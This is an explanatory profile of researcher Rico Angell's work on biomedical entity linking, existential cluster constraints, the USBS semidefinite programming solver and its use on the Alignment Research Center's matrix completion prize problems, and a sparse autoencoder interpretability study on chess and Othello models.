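# Rico Angell: from entity linking at UMass Amherst to interpretability and AI safety

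## Who is Rico Angell, and what did their entity-linking research do?

Rico Angell is a computer scientist who earned a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and went on to do postdoctoral research in AI safety at New York University. Much of their doctoral work was on how a computer can work out which documents or database records refer to the same person, gene or disease, and which only appear to.

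According to their curriculum vitae, Angell finished an engineering degree in computer science at the University of Michigan in May 2017 and began a doctorate under Andrew McCallum at UMass Amherst that September. They won a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship in 2019. They were a visiting researcher at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that funds biomedical research, in the summer of 2020, and an intern at Google Research in the summer of 2021. Their dissertation, Angell (2025), *Fast, Scalable, Warm-Start Semidefinite Programming with Application to Knowledge Editing*, is dated February 2025. Their web page lists their later post at NYU's Center for Data Science.

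Angell also co-wrote two papers in 2018 that were unrelated to entity linking. One, with Brittany Johnson, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou, presented Themis, which automatically tests software for discrimination. The other, with Daniel Sheldon, used Gaussian processes (a statistical method for estimating a smooth quantity from scattered readings) to infer hidden velocities from weather radar data.

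Angell's work on entities came out of McCallum's group, the Information Extraction and Synthesis Laboratory (IESL). McCallum's biography describes some twenty years of research on machine learning applied to text, including entity resolution and clustering. McCallum also created OpenReview, which several large machine-learning conferences use for peer review, so the group had a practical interest in telling authors apart. Angell could build on earlier work listed on IESL's publications page, including many papers on hierarchical clustering and a 2019 paper by Ari Kobren, Nicholas Monath and McCallum on user feedback in building knowledge bases. Monath co-authored all of Angell's entity papers.

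*Interactive Correlation Clustering with Existential Cluster Constraints*, the slides for a 2022 conference talk by Angell, Monath and colleagues, shows eleven records of researchers called Fernando Pereira. Some give a middle initial, and the affiliations include Edinburgh, Imperial College London, Porto, Penn, AT&T Labs and Google. Each record is a mention, meaning a stretch of text or a database record that refers to an entity, such as a person or substance. Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity. Entity resolution is clustering in which each group should contain all the mentions of exactly one entity, so here each group should contain all the records of one Pereira. Entity linking means deciding which entry in a knowledge base a mention refers to, where the knowledge base has one entry for each entity. A staff directory that lists every Pereira separately would let one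 link these records as well as resolve them.

### Linking mentions in groups

Entity linking is hard in biomedical text. The relevant version of the standard knowledge base, the Unified Medical Language System, has about 2.3 million entries, and only a small fraction of them have labelled examples for a model to learn from. The obvious approach links each mention separately, using the words around it to score candidate entries and pick the best. This fails when the mention is too generic or too specialised to identify alone. "Expression" could mean gene expression or the look on somebody's face, and the sentence around it may not show which is meant, even if the same abstract spelled out "gene expression" two lines earlier.

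Angell, Monath and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering-based Inference for Biomedical Entity Linking*, used each of the two lines to improve the other. Their method first shortlists entries for each mention by comparing short runs of characters, or n-grams. One neural network then processes a mention together with a candidate entry and rates the match, and another does the same for pairs of mentions. These ratings become the strengths of links in a graph whose points are the mentions and entries. The algorithm works through the links from strongest to weakest, merging the groups at either end of each one. This is single-linkage clustering, in which one strong link is enough to join two groups, however little their other members have in common. However, the algorithm skips any merger that would put two knowledge-base entries in the same group. Each mention is then linked to its group's entry.

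As an invented example, suppose the later mention, "expression", scores 0.5 against the entry for facial expression and 0.4 against the entry for gene expression. On its own, it would be linked to facial expression, which is wrong. Now suppose the earlier mention, "gene expression", scores 0.95 against the gene-expression entry, and the two mentions score 0.9 against each other. The algorithm makes the 0.95 merger first and the 0.9 merger second, which puts both mentions in a group with the correct entry. It then skips the 0.5 link, because that merger would add a second entry to the group. But a mistakenly high score between two mentions can cause several others to be linked to the wrong entry.

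Angell and colleagues used two datasets to test whether the trade is worth making. MedMentions is a large collection of titles and abstracts from biomedical papers. Sunil Mohan, who supervised Angell's stay at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and co-wrote the 2021 paper, helped create it. BC5CDR is a smaller collection that covers chemicals and diseases. The main outside baseline was TaggerOne, an older system for finding and linking biomedical terms. They also ran their own model with the clustering switched off for comparison.

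On MedMentions, when the systems were given the correct semantic type of each mention (such as disease or procedure), TaggerOne linked 73.8% of mentions correctly. The new model linked 76.8% correctly with independent decisions and 79.1% with clustering, so clustering accounted for a little under half of the improvement over TaggerOne and better scoring for the rest. Without the types, clustering raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 72.8% to 74.1%, compared with 2.3 points when types were given. The test without types is closer to ordinary use, since raw text doesn't include them. On BC5CDR, clustering added less than one point. *Clustering-based Inference for Biomedical Entity Linking* reports the gain as 0.8 points in its results table and 0.4 in its text.

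Angell was first author, and in the dissertation they list the paper among five publications "with major contribution from this author".

The shortlist limited all these figures, because scoring cannot recover the right entry if it is not among the candidates. On MedMentions, the n-gram method put the right entry in the top 64 for only 85.3% of mentions. Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the shortlisting step in *Entity Linking via Explicit Mention-Mention Coreference Modeling*. Dhruv Agarwal, the first author, had started working on clustering for entity resolution in an independent study mentored by Angell.

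Their retriever uses two neural networks to turn mentions and entries into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that a quick comparison can find an entry's neighbours among millions. Conventional training pulls each mention's vector towards the vector of its correct entry. Agarwal and colleagues instead built a tree for each entity during training, with the entry at the root and the mentions branching off it, and pulled each mention towards whatever was directly above it, which was often another mention. This way, an oddly worded mention doesn't have to resemble the entity's official name if it resembles another mention that does.

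With this training, the correct entry was in the top 64 for 95.67% of MedMentions mentions, against 87.73% for the better of two conventional procedures. Final linking accuracy rose less, from 74.1% with the 2021 method to 75.73%. On entities that had never appeared in training, the 2021 method was still more accurate, at 62.9% against 60.99%. On a second dataset, built from fan wikis, only one of three versions of the new training beat the baselines. Agarwal and colleagues explained that an entity in that dataset has at most three mentions, while one in MedMentions can have more than a thousand, so the method has few other mentions to draw on.

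Angell was also a middle author on two related papers led by Nishant Yadav. Both abstracts appear on the ACL Anthology's page *Rico Angell*. The 2021 paper grouped event mentions and entity mentions jointly, on the grounds that the two decisions depend on each other. (If two news reports describe the same election, the winners they name are probably the same person.) The 2022 paper addressed the large amount of computation needed by networks that read two texts together. It estimated all the pairwise scores from a small subset, which removed the need for a separate retriever.

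Researchers have since added large language models to the second stage to re-rank a shortlist, but these have not replaced the older designs. *BELXTR* (Garda and Leser, 2026) beat such a pipeline at distinguishing genes of different species, using a retriever that keeps a separate vector for each token (roughly a word or part of one). Garda and Leser argue that models which represent a whole mention with one vector average away the fine differences. This criticism also applies to the 2022 retriever.

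### Correcting clusters with ∃-constraints

All of these systems make mistakes. A person who knows the field can often quickly see that a cluster combines two researchers, but telling the software is harder. The usual way is to give it constraints on pairs of records. A must-link constraint puts two records in the same cluster, and a cannot-link constraint keeps them apart. Theorists still study these constraints. In *Towards Better-than-2 Approximation for Constrained Correlation Clustering*, Kalavas, Kipouridis and Varma (2025) studied how close an efficient algorithm can come to the best clustering that obeys them.

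In the paper that the Pereira slides accompanied, Angell, Monath and colleagues (2022) saw several drawbacks to using pairs. Making a sweeping change to a cluster pair by pair is slow. Users may have the whole cluster in mind ("the Pereira who went from Edinburgh to Google") and find it unnatural to break that down into pairs. An organisation may also not want users to look at the raw records.

Their replacement was the existential cluster constraint, or ∃-constraint, which one reads as "there-exists constraint". The user states that some cluster exists with certain features and without certain others. A feature here is an attribute of a record, such as a surname, an affiliation or the name of a co-author. Write Φ(C) for all the features found on any record in cluster C. A ∃-constraint has a set of wanted features ξ⁺ and a set of unwanted features ξ⁻, and C satisfies it when

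ξ⁺ ⊆ Φ(C) and ξ⁻ ∩ Φ(C) = ∅.

The wanted features can be scattered over different records in the cluster. A single record with an unwanted feature is enough to spoil it.

In chapter 4 of the dissertation, Angell gives an example with two authors, Alice Smith and Alice R. Smith. Alice Smith has written several papers with Bob Johnson, and Alice R. Smith has never written with anyone of that name. The software has put both authors' records in one cluster. The user responds with one ∃-constraint that has four parts:

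- wanted: first name "Alice"
- wanted: middle initial "R"
- wanted: last name "Smith"
- unwanted: co-author "Bob Johnson"

The existing cluster does not satisfy the constraint because it contains both the initial R and Bob Johnson's name. The software has to produce a cluster that contains the R but not Bob Johnson, which splits the two authors. With pair constraints, the user might have to enter many cannot-links for the papers that Alice Smith wrote with Bob Johnson.

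The constraint guarantees only that one suitable cluster exists, and the similarity scores determine the rest of the clustering. A paper that Alice Smith wrote without Bob Johnson could stay in the wrong cluster, and Angell acknowledges that the user may have to give further feedback.

Angell and colleagues proved that in the worst case, with k true clusters, pair feedback takes Ω(k²) more constraints than the total number of features that ∃-constraints need, so the gap grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of clusters. The proof in the dissertation uses a grid of k rows with ℓ records in each. The rows are the true clusters, but the similarity scores strongly favour the columns. Forcing the rows with pair constraints requires ℓ − 1 must-links to tie each row together, plus constraints to separate every row from every other row. The features are arranged so that each row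 lacks one feature that all the other rows have, which allows one ∃-constraint with ℓ + 1 features to pick out a row. Only k − 1 such constraints are needed, since the last row is whatever remains.

With 100 clusters of five records each, there are 594 features. The pair constraints total 400 must-links and 4,950 cannot-links, counting each pair of rows once. (Angell's proof counts cannot-links in both directions, which doubles their number but doesn't change how fast the total grows.) The grid is an artificial case built to make pair feedback look as bad as possible, so it is weak evidence about real records.

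The expressiveness of ∃-constraints makes them hard to compute with. Even deciding whether any clustering satisfies a given set of them is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Angell and colleagues therefore used a heuristic. It treats each constraint as another item to cluster alongside the records, solves an approximate version of the problem as a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation problem), and uses the solution to build a hierarchy of possible groups. It then selects from that hierarchy the clustering that satisfies the most constraints, using the similarity scores to break ties.

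Angell and colleagues ran their experiments on three public datasets of author records. The initial clusterings already scored between 80.8 and 83.4 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two clusterings and equals 100 for a perfect match. They then supplied corrections round by round until every record was in the right place, and measured the effort in "constraint units". Each feature in a ∃-constraint counted as one unit, and each must-link or cannot-link constraint counted as two because it involves two records. They tested the pair constraints both one at a time and in batches.

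| Dataset | Records | True authors | Units with ∃-constraints | Units with single pairs | Units with batched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 315 | 34 | 32 | 84 | 80 |
| QIAN | 410 | 77 | 65 | 146 | 152 |
| SCAD-zbMATH | 1,196 | 166 | 361 | 676 | 716 |

Angell and colleagues summarise this as nearly half as many inputs. ∃-constraints needed 40% as many units as the more efficient pair method on PubMed, 45% on QIAN and 53% on SCAD-zbMATH. The reduction was smallest on SCAD-zbMATH, the largest dataset, but three datasets are too few to call that a trend.

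The feedback came from a simulated oracle, a program with access to the correct clustering, rather than from people. In each round, the oracle found the true cluster that the software had reproduced worst. It then chose one informative feature from the records already in place, one from each cluster that held missing records, and one from each true cluster whose records the software had wrongly included. The oracle made no mistakes and could search all of a dataset's features, between 8,203 and 14,093 of them, without effort, whereas a human user would have to find an informative feature first. The unit count also assumes that choosing a feature takes as much effort as choosing a record, which may understate or overstate the work of choosing a feature, depending on the user interface.

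So the experiments are good evidence that a ∃-constraint carries more information per selection than a pair does. Angell and colleagues "posit" that people would find it more natural, and a user study could test this. The privacy argument also needs caution, because users can give this feedback without opening a record, but the features displayed in these experiments included names and fragments of email addresses.

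Angell and colleagues named false constraints from users, malicious or otherwise, as a problem for future work. In spring 2023, Angell supervised two students on modelling the uncertainty of human feedback in entity resolution. Angell and colleagues also wanted an efficient way to take in new records and constraints as they arrive. Each extra ∃-constraint changes the semidefinite program only slightly, but a solver that starts from scratch has to repeat the whole computation. Angell spent the last part of the doctorate on this problem.

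## What did Angell's optimisation research have to do with AI alignment?

The solver Angell built for clustering and other general optimisation problems had no direct connection to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. But in January 2024, they applied the same kind of solver to two mathematical questions from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of alignment.

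### Semidefinite programs

In the dissertation, Angell introduces a semidefinite program, or SDP, as the problem of choosing a vector for each of n objects to maximise one weighted sum of the vectors' dot products while keeping other weighted sums within set limits. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

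One of Angell's examples is MaxCut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point i gets a number vᵢ, which is 1 or −1 depending on its group. The link between points i and j then contributes (1 − vᵢvⱼ)/2, which is 1 if the link crosses between groups and 0 if it doesn't. Finding the best division is NP-hard. The SDP replaces the numbers with vectors of length 1, which makes the problem much easier but changes the answer slightly. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can cross between groups. In the SDP, the three vectors can point 120 degrees apart, so each link contributes 0.75 and the total is 2.25. A rounding step then has to turn the vectors back into two groups.

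Solvers usually work with the dot products themselves, arranged in an n × n matrix X. A symmetric matrix is a table of dot products exactly when it is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so.) In this form the SDP is

maximise ⟨C, X⟩ subject to 𝒜(X) = b and X ⪰ 0,

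where ⟨C, X⟩ is the weighted sum, 𝒜(X) = b lists the constraints and X ⪰ 0 means that X is positive semidefinite.

For clustering with user feedback, each record and each ∃-constraint (a user's statement that a cluster with certain features exists) gets a vector. A dot product near 1 means two items belong together. For each feature the user wants, the dot products between the ∃-constraint and the records that could supply that feature must add up to at least 1. Each new ∃-constraint adds only one vector and a few conditions. In the 2022 experiments, the simulated user gave 14 ∃-constraints on PubMed, 27 on QIAN and 139 on SCAD-zbMATH.

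Much of the solution should carry over from one round to the next, so starting each round from the previous solution (a warm start) could save a lot of work. But nobody knows how to effectively warm-start interior-point methods, the standard SDP solvers. These methods reach high precision in few steps, but Angell says the computation per step grows as n⁶ or faster, which rules them out for large problems anyway.

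### The USBS solver

Angell and McCallum (2023), in *Fast, Scalable, Warm-Start Semidefinite Programming with Spectral Bundling and Sketching*, presented a solver called Unified Spectral Bundling with Sketching, or USBS. The paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Instead of searching for the matrix directly, USBS looks for one number per constraint, collected in a list y. When all the constraints are equalities, it minimises

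f(y) = α · max{λmax(C − 𝒜\*y), 0} + ⟨b, y⟩.

Here 𝒜\*y is the sum of the constraint matrices weighted by y, and λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The first term is a penalty that applies when that eigenvalue is above zero. If α is large enough, the minimum of f equals the maximum of the original SDP. Inequality constraints only add the condition that their entries in y cannot be negative.

The main cost of computing f is finding one extreme eigenvalue, which is cheap when most of the matrix is zeros. The difficulty is that the slope of f can change abruptly. USBS therefore keeps a simpler model of f, which never rises above f itself, and improves it at each step:

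1. It minimises the model plus a penalty for moving far from the current point, which gives a candidate.
2. It computes f at the candidate, together with the leading eigenvectors there.
3. If f has dropped by a set fraction of what the model predicted (a quarter in the MaxCut experiments), it moves to the candidate. Otherwise it stays where it is.
4. In either case, it adds the new eigenvectors to the model.

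Memory is the other obstacle. For the largest network in the experiments, with 3.7 million points, X would have more than 10¹³ entries. USBS can instead store a sketch, which is X multiplied by a random matrix with only a few columns. Angell and McCallum used ten columns for MaxCut, so the sketch for this network has about 37 million numbers, which are enough to rebuild an approximation of X. The solver never has to read X while it runs, so the approximation error does not build up. Angell and McCallum did not use the sketch for the small clustering problems.

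They mainly compared USBS with CGAL, an earlier solver that also relies on eigenvectors and sketching. At step t, CGAL replaces a fraction 2/(t + 1) of its current matrix with new material. At t = 1 that fraction is 1, so CGAL discards the starting matrix, however good it was. USBS has no such schedule, which makes it better suited to warm starts.

Angell and McCallum ran both solvers on ten MaxCut networks with between 16,000 and 3.7 million points. USBS reached the required accuracy on all ten in 28 hours or less, while CGAL failed to reach it within 72 hours on seven of them. The headline 500-fold speed-up comes from a network called fe_body, whose matrix has over 2 billion entries. USBS took 5 minutes on it and CGAL took 45 hours.

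The required accuracy was loose, allowing relative errors of up to 0.1 in both the objective and the constraints. Solving the SDP faster also doesn't necessarily produce a much better division of the network. In a 12-hour run on another of the ten networks, USBS's cut was only marginally better than CGAL's. Angell acknowledges in the dissertation that USBS has difficulty reaching high accuracy and performs badly on problems with many constraints. On one such problem, a sparse form of principal component analysis, an existing solver called SCS beat it.

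For clustering, warm starts made solving 20 to 100 times faster on average per ∃-constraint, but total solving time fell only by a factor of two to three, because the old solution didn't help in some rounds and those rounds took up much of the total. The smaller figure better reflects how long a user would wait over a whole session. Warm starts did not speed up CGAL on these problems and often slowed it down.

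### What "knowledge editing" meant

The full title of Angell's dissertation names two applications of the solver, "Knowledge Editing" and "Mixed Integer Semidefinite Optimization". McCallum chaired the committee, and the other members were Daniel Sheldon, Cameron Musco and J. Zico Kolter.

In research on language models, "knowledge editing" usually means changing a fact stored in a model's weights. In Angell's application, the user edits a set of clusters, using ∃-constraints to correct entity-resolution output. They list neural network verification, which tries to prove that a network has some property, as one use of SDPs, but none of their experiments tests it.

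"Mixed integer" refers to SDPs in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Angell's earlier clustering method could leave some ∃-constraints unsatisfied because it rounded an approximate solution. The dissertation adds a search that tries different records as the source of each wanted feature. It solves an SDP for each choice and abandons branches that cannot beat the best clustering found so far. Starting each SDP from the solution one level up in the search tree roughly halved the solving time. The search also needed fewer ∃-constraints to reach the correct clustering, since it satisfied each one as it arrived. Angell presents the method as a proof of concept.

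### ARC's matrix completion problems

A curriculum vitae from late in the doctorate gives Angell's research interests as machine learning, optimisation and human-centred AI. Alignment is not on the list. But the solver suited a pair of questions that ARC had published in 2023. ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either one:

- **Question 1.** Given m entries of an n × n symmetric matrix, including the diagonal, can one tell in time Õ(nm) whether some choice of the missing entries makes the matrix positive semidefinite?
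- **Question 2.** Given an n × n matrix A and m entries of AAᵀ, can one find, in time Õ(nm), some positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with those entries?

The notation Õ omits logarithmic factors, including those that depend on the required precision. For question 1, ARC would also have accepted a proof that the task is at least as hard as multiplying two full matrices or testing whether a full matrix is positive semidefinite.

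Suppose a 3 × 3 matrix has ones on the diagonal and M₁₂ = M₂₃ = 0.9, but M₁₃ is missing. Completing the matrix means choosing M₁₃ so that the entries are dot products of three vectors of length 1. A dot product of 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees, so the first and third vectors can be at most about 52 degrees apart, and M₁₃ must lie between 0.62 and 1. With four vectors, there may be no completion. If the known entries include M₁₂ = M₂₃ = M₃₄ = 0.9 and M₁₄ = 0, none exists, because the first and fourth vectors can be at most about 78 degrees apart and a dot product of 0 requires a right angle.

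ARC asked because it was looking for "heuristic estimators", procedures that estimate a quantity, such as the variance of a neural network's output, from an incomplete argument and revise the estimate when given a better one. A simple example is a network that only multiplies its inputs by a matrix A. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, AAᵀ contains the variances and covariances of the outputs, and vᵀAAᵀv is the variance of the sum of the outputs weighted by v. Computing m entries of AAᵀ takes about nm time. ARC wanted to fill in the rest in a similar amount of time without implying a negative variance for any v, which a positive semidefinite completion guarantees.

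In a short note, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, Angell (2024) recast both questions as SDPs. The unknown matrix is the completion, and each known entry is a constraint. The objective is zero because any completion will do. Answering question 1 then means determining whether the SDP has a solution, and answering question 2 means finding one.

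With C = 0, the function f equals zero at y = 0, and it can never fall below zero if a completion exists. The solver can therefore start at y = 0, and if it ever finds a negative value, it has proved that there is no completion. Each step needs the leading eigenvector of a matrix with only about m nonzero entries. With ε as the error allowed, Angell gives these running times:

- question 1: Õ(min{nm/ε, m/ε^(3/2)})
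- question 2, storing the full matrix: Õ(n²/ε² + min{nm/ε², m/ε^(5/2)})
- question 2, storing a sketch: Õ(n√m/ε² + min{nm/ε², m/ε^(5/2)})

Angell states at the outset that none of these meets ARC's target. The running times grow polynomially with 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, but ARC had asked for logarithmic growth. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.00001 multiplies log(1/ε) by 2.5, but 1/ε by a thousand and 1/ε² by a million.

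The argument for question 1 also has a gap. Angell measures the error by how far the minimum of f lies below zero. But doubling every number in y doubles f(y), so if f is negative anywhere, it falls without limit and has no minimum. One could instead measure how closely a positive semidefinite matrix can match the known entries, as Angell does for question 2, but this takes on the order of 1/ε² steps rather than 1/ε. The step counts for both questions also treat the steepness of f as a constant. With ones on the diagonal, α must exceed n, so the steepness can grow with the matrix, and the worst case may take more steps than the formulas give.

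ARC had come to doubt its original target before Angell's note appeared. In the discussion under *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, a commenter who had worked with Som Bagchi explained the difficulty through a related task, finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that is mostly zeros. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix takes little computation per step, but the number of steps grows polynomially with the precision. Repeatedly squaring the matrix takes far fewer steps, but the zeros soon fill in and each step then takes much more computation. Angell's method is like the first approach in that each step takes little computation.

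ARC replied in the same discussion that it strongly suspected the logarithmic version of question 1 was unsolvable. It said it would reward an O(mn/ε) algorithm that could distinguish matrices with no completion from those with a completion whose smallest eigenvalue is at least ε times its largest. The running time Angell stated for question 1 has that form, but they did not prove that their method can distinguish the two cases, and the contest had closed by then.

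ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* reported no complete solution and three partial awards of $500, one to Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for their analysis in a comment. The post's author guessed that polynomial dependence on the precision was achievable and logarithmic dependence was not, and expected even the weaker result to be challenging. Angell wrote that their results "somewhat support" this view. They support the first half of the guess, subject to the gaps above, but are little evidence for the second half, since one slow algorithm can't rule out a faster one.

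By then ARC had also stopped expecting its estimators to need such completions. It now required the estimate of vᵀAAᵀv to be non-negative only when someone supplied a proof for that particular v, rather than for every v at once. This allows the filled-in matrix to have negative eigenvalues that nobody has found yet. ARC has continued to work on estimation, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* describe a later contest, with prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, for methods that use the internals of randomly generated neural networks to estimate their properties.

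## How did Angell come to work on sparse autoencoders, and what was their part?

In 2024, while still a doctoral student, Angell co-wrote *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024). Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally. The paper used language models trained on chess and Othello to test sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts. Angell was the fourth of nine authors and trained the autoencoders for the experiments.

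### The collaboration

David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University in Boston, had the original idea, according to the paper's statement of author contributions. Bau's curriculum vitae also lists co-authorship of the earlier paper that introduced the Othello model. Samuel Marks, the last author, was a postdoctoral researcher in the lab. Open Philanthropy recommended $116,072 for that position in September 2023, according to its *Northeastern University* grant page.

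Some of the other authors had documented links to the lab or to AI safety. A proposal on the funding site Manifund describes a plan for Can Rager to work with Marks and Bau on tracing how autoencoder features combine inside a model. MATS, a programme that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security, lists Adam Karvonen, Benjamin Wright and Rager as its fellows on its page for the paper by Karvonen and colleagues. It lists Angell only as an author.

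The paper lists Angell's affiliation as UMass Amherst. The acknowledgements mention two UMass research centres and computing equipment paid for by a Massachusetts research fund. Angell was the only author from UMass, so this support probably went to their share of the work. Bau's curriculum vitae does not list Angell among the people Bau supervised, and neither the paper nor Angell's web page, *Rico Angell*, explains how they joined the group.

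### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the chess and Othello models, the list has 512 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One hypothesis is that the model represents each property as a direction in this 512-dimensional space, and that it has more directions than dimensions. This can work if only a few properties apply at once.

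A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the directions. It takes the activations x and rebuilds them as

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature. (In Angell's clustering work, "feature" meant an attribute of a record.) The non-negative number fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this input, and b is a constant. The SAEs in the paper had 4,096 or 8,192 features. Standard training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …), which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The training data has no labels, so nobody decides in advance what the features should represent.

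This makes an SAE hard to evaluate. Researchers can count how many features are active at once (L0). They can also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much of its predictive ability remains ("loss recovered"). But an SAE could do well on both measures with features that nobody can interpret. Researchers can also look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common, but these judgements are slow and vary from person to person. For ordinary text, they can't check the features against a correct list, because nobody knows the full set of properties that a language model represents.

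### Using board games as an answer key

Chess and Othello provide some known correct answers to check against, because code can work out the board position after every move. Karvonen and colleagues used two existing eight-layer models. One was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million chess games between people. The training data contained only lists of moves, yet the chess model proposes a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be difficult without keeping track of the pieces. Earlier researchers had also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained with labels, to read the board from both models' activations.

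Karvonen and colleagues defined a board state property (BSP) as a yes-or-no fact about a position, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128, because there are only two colours of disc. The researchers also added BSPs for chess strategy, such as whether the player to move is in check.

They compared a feature with a BSP by turning the feature into a classifier that is "on" when its strength exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. Precision is the share of "on" positions where the BSP is true, and recall is the share of positions with a true BSP where the feature is on. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both precision and recall are high.

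The first metric, coverage, takes the best F1 score that any single feature achieves on each BSP and averages these scores over the set of BSPs, G:

Cov = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_{i,t} F1(feature i at threshold t; g).

The second, board reconstruction, allows several features to share the work. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues found every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some BSP. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a BSP was true whenever at least one of its high-precision features was on. They then compared the predicted board P(x) with the real board b and averaged over the test positions, D:

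Rec = (1/|D|) Σ_x max_t F1(P(x); b).

Suppose a feature is on when White has a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4. As a detector for the knight alone, it has a precision of 0.98 but a recall of only 0.30, because the knight is often on f3 without that pawn. Its F1 score is about 0.46, which is poor for coverage, but its precision is above 0.95, so it qualifies for reconstruction. If two more features have the same precision and recall but detect the knight in different board positions, the three together have a recall of 0.90 and an F1 score of about 0.94.

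### What the experiments found

The group released more than 500 SAEs for each game, trained on activations from after the sixth layer. They used four training methods, which combined two SAE designs with two kinds of penalty. For comparison, they also trained SAEs on copies of the game models with random weights, which had learned nothing about either game. The best scores for the pieces on the board were:

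| Score | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The large difference between SAEs on trained and untrained models is good evidence that the SAEs picked up something the game models had learned. Karvonen and colleagues also left out pieces on their starting squares, since an SAE could get those right just by detecting how early in the game it was. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, where probes find little information about the board, scored 0.01 on reconstruction without those pieces and 0.52 with them.

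Reconstruction was much higher than coverage because many features detected combinations of pieces, as in the invented example. Low coverage is therefore not necessarily a fault in the SAE. If the chess model represents common formations rather than single pieces, an accurate SAE should find formations too. The shortfall in reconstruction is harder to excuse, because the probes show that the activations contain nearly the whole board and the SAEs recovered less of it. The probes did, however, have the advantage of labelled examples. The shortfall in chess may also be larger than the table suggests. An appendix to the paper gives the best chess scores as 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage, without explaining why they differ from the table.

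Results for chess strategy varied widely. The SAEs scored 0.92 on reconstruction for whether an en passant capture was available, while SAEs on the untrained model scored zero. They scored only 0.20 for pins and 0.13 for forks. The linear probes also did badly on these, at 0.67 and 0.68, so the chess model may not represent them in a form that an SAE could find. A high score can be misleading. The SAEs scored 0.97 for whether the player to move still had a queen, but those on the untrained model scored 0.95, probably because queens tend to disappear as a game goes on.

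SAEs with 8,192 features looked no better than those with 4,096 on the older metrics, L0 and loss recovered, but they scored higher on the new ones, coverage and reconstruction. One would expect a larger SAE to capture more, so this is some evidence that the new metrics measure something useful.

### p-annealing

The group also used the metrics to test a new training method, p-annealing. The standard penalty adds up the strengths of the features, so it weakens even those needed for the reconstruction. It is also the same for one feature at strength 4 as for two at strength 2, although the first is sparser. Ideally, the penalty would count the active features, but that count changes in jumps, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow.

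p-annealing replaces the standard penalty with λ(f₁(x)ᵖ + f₂(x)ᵖ + …). At p = 1 this is the standard penalty, and as p approaches zero it approaches a count of active features. At p = 0.2, one feature at strength 4 costs about 1.3 (before multiplying by λ), while two at strength 2 cost about 2.3, so the sparser option is now cheaper. Training that starts with a low p tends to get stuck in poor solutions. The method therefore keeps p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowers it gradually to 0.2, adjusting λ along the way so that the overall strength of the penalty stays about the same.

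Standard SAEs trained this way had better coverage than those trained with the ordinary penalty. They roughly matched gated SAEs, an existing design that computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. This is useful in practice because gated SAEs are more complex and need 50% more computation each time they run. On chess, however, gated SAEs still did better on loss recovered.

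The contributions statement credits Wright with the first experiments on values of p below 1. Wright, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Marks then proposed p-annealing, and Wright led its implementation.

### What Angell contributed

The statement credits only Angell with training the SAEs used in the experiments. Training each SAE on 300 million tokens took well under a day on a single high-end graphics processor. Training more than a thousand of them across the two games was still a large computing job, and every comparison in the paper depended on it.

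Angell also helped Marks, Rager, Wright and Jannik Brinkmann implement the training algorithms, and was among several authors who ran side experiments with older dictionary-learning methods, toy problems and ordinary language. The statement describes these experiments as a source of "valuable intuition". Angell was one of seven main drafters of the text.

The statement credits Karvonen and Brinkmann, but not Angell, with designing the metrics, choosing the BSPs and training the linear probes. Others helped with the first two. Angell's recorded part was therefore mainly in engineering and experiments, and their dissertation does not list the paper among the publications to which they made a major contribution. The work was presented as a talk at an interpretability workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and later as a poster at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning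 conference.

### Limits and later work

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics apply only to chess and Othello, and that SAEs may behave differently on other models. The researchers chose the BSPs themselves, so an SAE gets no credit for finding a real property that is not on their list. They also did not test whether a high-scoring SAE is more useful for other interpretability tasks.

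Outside researchers Kutasov and Steinberg found another problem with one of the released chess SAEs. Their paper, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, examines 30 features that the original group had identified as perfect classifiers for whether the player to move was in check. Chess notation marks check with a plus sign, even though the position already shows it. When they deleted the sign and left the moves unchanged, the 30 features almost never activated.

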